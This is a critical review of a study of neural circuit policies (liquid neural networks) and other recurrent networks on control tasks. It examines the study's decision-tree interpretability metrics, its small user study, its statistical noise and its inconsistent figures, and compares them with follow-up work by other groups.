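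All three size measures also give their best possible score to a neuron for which the method finds no rule, so a network with no rules for any of its neurons would rank as the most interpretable. The method found no rule for neuron 7 of the driving NCP, and Wang and colleagues count its unsplit tree as one path with no conditions and no variables. The NCP's reported vertical size of 4.12 is 33 paths divided by 8 neurons. Without neuron 7, it would be 32 paths divided by 7 neurons, or 4.57. The GRU and the LSTM each have one such neuron too, and leaving out all three neurons does not change the order of the networks.

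### The test with ten people

Wang and colleagues also tested interpretability without counting paths, in a study with ten participants. For each question, participants saw a camera image from the driving task and the rules inferred from a network's neurons, and had to say which of two steering angles the network would choose. One was the network's real choice, and the other was a random angle in the opposite direction. Participants could say they were unsure and tick a box if the rules did not help. There were 62 questions about the NCP and 62 about the other designs, although the paper gives the total as 144.

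| Rules from | Accuracy | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| NCP | 0.648 | 0.971 |
| Other networks | 0.603 | 0.814 |

Satisfaction is the share of questions where the participant left the box unticked. The difference in satisfaction is large compared with the spread between participants, so people seem to have found the NCP's rules more helpful. However, someone who ignored the box would count as fully satisfied. The difference in accuracy is about three questions out of 62, which is smaller than the spread between participants.

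The study cannot show whether the rules helped, or by how much, because no group saw the image alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rules are useful because accuracy was above 0.5, the level of random guessing. But everyone also saw the image, and if the road bends left, most people will guess that the car steers left, regardless of the rules.

The study also recorded response times, but the paper does not report them. This is unfortunate because Lage and colleagues found their clearest effects in response times, while accuracy hardly changed.

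### Scoring the policy directly

Researchers can also estimate interpretability without human raters or fitted trees, by measuring how long a policy takes to compute an action and how much memory it uses. These measures are proxies for simulatability, which is whether a person could work through the calculation in a reasonable time. Researchers can use them to score a neural network and a compact program distilled from it on the same scale.

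With this approach, a neuron that no tree can describe does not make a network look simpler. But time and memory don't measure what a neuron responds to, which is what Wang and colleagues want to know. They might also produce a different ranking, since an NCP that relies on a numerical solver would score worse because the solver is slow, however short the NCP's rules are.

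## How liquid and other networks scored

Wang and colleagues trained all six designs on the pendulum, HalfCheetah and lane-keeping tasks. The pendulum's motor has to swing it up and hold it upright with as little torque as possible, and HalfCheetah earns reward for running forward. In the lane-keeping task, the car drives in VISTA, a simulator that builds its images from recordings of real drives.

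### Training and matching the networks

Wang's team trained the pendulum and HalfCheetah networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard trial-and-error algorithm that adjusts a policy towards actions that earned more reward. The pendulum policy receives three numbers (the sine and cosine of the angle, and the angular velocity) and outputs a torque. Its training stopped when the average reward reached −500 or after a million steps. The HalfCheetah policy receives 17 numbers, which a first layer expands into 256 features, and outputs six joint torques. It trained for up to 12 million steps. For each task, the team trained five networks of each design from different random seeds and averaged their results.

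The driving networks learned by imitation from about 200,000 camera images paired with the right commands. Wang and colleagues wrote in the 2022 version that the images came from roughly two hours of real driving and that a conventional controller with access to the true state computed the commands. They tested each policy by starting the car at 100 random places and letting it drive for about 10 seconds. They report a single figure per design for this task, with no spread, so readers can't tell how much a second training run would change it.

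Wang and colleagues matched the designs by the number of interpreted neurons and gave every design except the NCP an extra layer the size of the NCP's interneuron layer. The match is inexact because the pendulum trees describe the LSTM's four outputs but not its four memory values, which make up half of its internal state.

### Where the NCP leads

The table gives the mutual information gap (higher is better), the variance score (lower is better) and the number of decision paths per neuron (lower is better) for the pendulum (P), locomotion (L) and driving (D).

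| Network | Gap, P | Gap, L | Gap, D | Variance, P | Variance, L | Variance, D | Paths, P | Paths, L | Paths, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.301 | 0.182 | 0.135 | 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.012 | 5.00 | 5.66 | 4.88 |
| GRU | 0.276 | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.016 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 3.88 |
| LSTM | 0.230 | 0.145 | 0.195 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 4.75 | 5.62 | 4.25 |
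| ODE-RNN | 0.306 | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 4.90 | 6.00 | 5.25 |
| CfC | 0.289 | 0.160 | 0.139 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 4.70 | 5.94 | 5.50 |
| NCP | 0.365 | 0.216 | 0.390 | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 3.45 | 3.94 | 4.12 |

The NCP has the largest gap on every task. Counting modularity, path length and cognitive chunks as well, it comes first in 13 of 18 comparisons. Four of the five it loses are in driving, where the GRU has the fewest paths, the shortest paths and the fewest variables per tree, and the LSTM has the best modularity. The GRU's advantage is small, with 31 paths across its eight neurons compared with the NCP's 33. The fifth is variance on the pendulum, where the LSTM scores lowest.

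Some of these leads could be noise. On the pendulum, the NCP's gap is 0.059 larger than that of the ODE-RNN, which comes second. The spreads over five runs are 0.052 and 0.041, so if these are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.052²/5 + 0.041²/5) = 0.030

A lead of two standard errors with so few runs gives a p-value of about 0.08. In locomotion, the lead is 0.028 with a standard error of 0.023, which gives a p-value of about 0.25. The driving lead is much bigger, at twice the runner-up's gap, and exceeds any spread between runs on the other two tasks, but it comes from one network per design.

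Only the number of paths in locomotion shows a difference clearly larger than the noise. The NCP averages 3.94 paths per neuron and the next best design 5.62, a difference of more than nine standard errors. Wang and colleagues also list every rule for one network of each design. The rules for the ten NCP neurons contain 81 conditions, compared with 148 to 171 for the other designs. That gives a reader much less to take in, provided the difference isn't an effect of the pruning threshold.

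### The other liquid network

The CfC also has liquid neurons but mostly doesn't score well, so liquid neurons alone don't seem to make a network interpretable. Its gap is the second lowest in both locomotion and driving. In driving it also has the most paths, the longest paths, the most variables per tree and the worst variance score. Understanding its eight driving neurons means reading 107 conditions, compared with 66 for the NCP and 60 for the GRU.

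The pendulum is the exception, with the CfC second to the NCP on all three size measures. The CfC whose rules appear in the paper has 20 conditions, fewer than the NCP's 26. But those rules never use velocity, so they may be short because of what the trees failed to capture. The CfC's gap on this task ranks fourth of six, and it varied more between runs than any other design's.

In the study, one liquid design scored best and the other scored around or below average, so it would be misleading to say that liquid networks as a group scored best.

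### Wiring or neurons

The two liquid designs differ in both their wiring and their equations. The study cannot separate the effects of these differences because it tests no network that combines NCP wiring with ordinary neurons, and none that connects the NCP's neurons all-to-all.

The NCPs are wired much more sparsely than the other networks. The pendulum NCP has 2 of the 16 possible synapses among its four command neurons, the locomotion NCP has 6 of 100, and the driving NCP has 6 of 64. In the GRU, LSTM, ODE-RNN and CfC, every interpreted neuron can influence every other at the next step. Sparse wiring may well give neurons more distinct roles, whatever equation they follow, but it doesn't limit a neuron to a few state variables. In locomotion, each of the 256 features mixes all 17 inputs, so any command neuron could respond to all of them.

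Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses*, tested the missing combinations on a similar lane-keeping task. Hasani and Rus are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent check. They compared liquid neurons with those of a continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN), which follow a differential equation with a fixed time constant. The networks learned from recordings of human drivers in summer and winter, then drove in VISTA. As one measure of interpretability, the researchers correlated each neuron's activity with the car's trajectory, ignored the sign, and averaged over the neurons:

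| Neurons | Number | Wiring | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 19 | NCP | 0.662 | 0.636 |
| Liquid | 19 | All-to-all | 0.661 | 0.698 |
| CT-RNN | 19 | NCP | 0.649 | 0.630 |
| CT-RNN | 64 | NCP | 0.568 | 0.524 |
| CT-RNN | 64 | All-to-all | 0.395 | 0.321 |

With NCP wiring and 19 neurons, the type of neuron makes almost no difference. With liquid neurons, the wiring makes no difference in summer, and all-to-all wiring does slightly better in winter. Either liquid neurons or NCP wiring seems to be enough to score well on this measure, and only the network with neither scores badly. That network is also one of the two largest, and there is no all-to-all CT-RNN with 19 neurons to compare it with. Size clearly matters, because going from 19 to 64 neurons with NCP wiring lowers the correlation by 0.08 in summer and 0.11 in winter. Replacing NCP wiring with all-to-all wiring at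 64 neurons lowers it by a further 0.17 and 0.20.

Farsang and colleagues conclude that liquid neurons are the most interpretable regardless of wiring. For the 19-neuron NCPs, this conclusion is based on differences of 0.013 and 0.006, which are much smaller than the reported spreads of around 0.3.

A later study, Farsang and Grosu's *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (2026), tested smaller all-to-all networks, giving every design 19 neurons and training each three times. Over a one-kilometre drive, the original liquid neurons followed the bends of the road smoothly, while LSTM, GRU and CT-RNN neurons followed them with more scatter. Farsang and Grosu also tested a newer cell with a second input-dependent quantity, its capacitance, which affects how fast it reacts. Its two variants averaged correlations of 0.652 and 0.645 in summer and 0.693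 and 0.766 in winter. Farsang and Grosu write that these are more than 1.5 times better than the other models, but in their own figures, another design scored 0.666 in summer, higher than both variants.

Liquid neurons seem to track the road better when wiring and size are held equal. Hasani did not take part in this study, but his former adviser, Grosu, helped invent both liquid networks and NCPs.

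Neither study measured disentanglement, as Wang and colleagues did. If all 19 neurons copied the steering command, the correlation would be close to 1 and the network would look perfectly interpretable, even though no neuron would have a distinct role. The results therefore can't explain why the NCP had the largest gap. To explain that, someone would have to compute the gap for all four combinations of wiring and neuron type in networks of the same size.

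### Other tree settings and inconsistent figures

Wang and colleagues tried five tree settings on the pendulum and report that the gap gives "consistent top-1 results". The NCP ranks first at four of the five settings, though at the harshest pruning it leads the CfC by only 0.01. When each leaf must hold at least 20% of the recorded steps, the fully connected network leads with 0.380 and the NCP has 0.343.

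The NCP's modularity ranking is less stable. It comes first only at the setting used for the main results, and fourth at two of the other four settings.

The modularity figures are also inconsistent. The main pendulum results and the robustness check share one setting, where their figures should match. The figures for the variance score and the gap do match, but for modularity only the NCP's does. The GRU's modularity is 0.910 in one set of results and 0.955 in the other, which moves it from fifth to second, 0.0001 behind the NCP. Wang and his co-authors don't explain the difference, so the NCP's first place for modularity on the pendulum should probably count as a tie.

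Two more figures look like errors. The fully connected network's gap is 0.028 at the lightest pruning and about 0.3 at the next setting, while the other networks' gaps barely change, so a digit is probably out of place. In driving, the same network's gap and logic conflict are both 0.1354, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Neither possible error affects the NCP's lead at the main setting.

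### How well the networks did their tasks

A network that has learned little may have simple neurons, so the scores mean more if the policies work about equally well. These are the averages that Wang and colleagues report, with higher being better in each column:

| Network | Pendulum reward | Locomotion reward | Share of route driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −489 | 5,187 | 1.00 |
| GRU | −560 | 3,857 | 0.92 |
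| LSTM | −468 | 4,123 | 1.00 |
| ODE-RNN | −534 | 3,473 | 0.42 |
| CfC | −489 | 5,195 | 0.99 |
| NCP | −557 | 5,823 | 1.00 |

On the pendulum, the NCP scored second worst, and its reward had a spread of 117 between runs, compared with 8 for the CfC. According to the 2022 version, some runs learned too slowly to reach the target of −500. The NCP's average reward suggests that its runs were among them, so some of its tidy pendulum rules may come from controllers that were still learning.

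Locomotion is much better evidence for the NCP. It has the highest reward and by far the smallest spread, 513 against 1,449 to 2,459 for the others, so it clearly combines short rules with good running. However, the averages for the other designs include some poor runners, whose neurons may be harder to describe because their movements are erratic. Scoring only the successful runs would show how much this affects the comparison.

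In driving, the ODE-RNN covered 42% of the route, so its scores come from a policy that failed. The GRU, which has the shortest driving rules, drove slightly worse than the NCP.

Hasani and Rus, who ran this comparison with three colleagues, helped invent both the NCP and the CfC. The team used the same training parameters for all designs within each task and mentions no separate tuning. However, inventors usually know which settings suit their own design, and the team chose the number of synapses in the NCP for each task. Deliberate favouritism is unlikely, since they also published the CfC's poor scores, but a replication by people with no stake in either design would be stronger evidence than another study from the same group.

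### A transformer scored by the same method

Wang and colleagues also tried the method on a much larger network, a Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from the sequence of earlier states, actions and rewards. The pretrained model they used earns a reward of about 10,000 in HalfCheetah, well above the NCP's 5,823. They fitted trees to the 128 numbers from which it predicts its action.

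| Network | Variance | Gap | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 0.007 | 0.167 | 0.981 |
| NCP, locomotion | 0.011 | 0.216 | 0.979 |

The transformer scores better than the NCP on variance and slightly better on modularity. Its gap is smaller than the NCP's but larger than the CfC's or the LSTM's. Taken at face value, these scores put the transformer among the more interpretable networks in the study.

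A network can score well on interpretability even if few people would call it interpretable after looking at its rules. The three scores are averages over neurons or behaviours, so having 128 neurons to read instead of 10 doesn't in itself lower the scores. Wang's team acknowledge that the number of rules makes the explanation much more work to read, but they don't report how large the transformer's explanations are.

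To shrink the list of behaviours, they tried deriving it from ten combinations of the 128 numbers, which capture 82% of the variation. It isn't clear whether they calculated the scores before or after this step. If they calculated them before, there could be up to 1,024 behaviours, enough to push modularity towards 1 almost automatically. They fairly call the trial a minimal experiment, but it does show that a network doesn't need liquid neurons or a small size to get good disentanglement scores.

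### Tests by other groups

No group without ties to the inventors seems to have repeated the comparison of NCPs with other networks. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) is the closest independent work, and it applies a similar method to ordinary networks. Jiang and colleagues trained fully connected networks with three layers of 64 neurons to play blackjack and to land a simulated spacecraft. They then looked for a logical formula that was true exactly when a neuron was active. Their formulas can use "or" and "not" as well as "and".

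Wang and colleagues scored how well a neuron matched a formula by dividing the number of states where the neuron is active and the formula holds by the number where at least one of these is true. In the landing task, one neuron matched "both legs are touching the ground" with a score of 0.984, and another matched a formula for the lower left part of the screen with a score of 0.840. Both are readable neurons in a dense network with no liquid parts. Scores are inflated for neurons that are nearly always active, since any formula that is nearly always true will match them.

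Jiang and colleagues also tried to show that the formulas explain the network's actions. One neuron responds when the lander is to the right of the pad. Moving the lander to the left turned this neuron off and changed the action from the left engine to the main engine. But moving the lander also changes the input to every other neuron, so the test doesn't show that this neuron caused the change in action. Removing single neurons, as Wang's team did with the driving NCP, is a better way to test whether a neuron causes an action.

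The most relevant finding for NCPs is that the match between neurons and formulas fell steadily as Jiang and colleagues widened their networks' layers, even though every version solved the task. They attribute this to knowledge spreading over more neurons. Keeping a network small apparently makes its neurons easier to describe, even when the neurons are ordinary and the wiring is dense.
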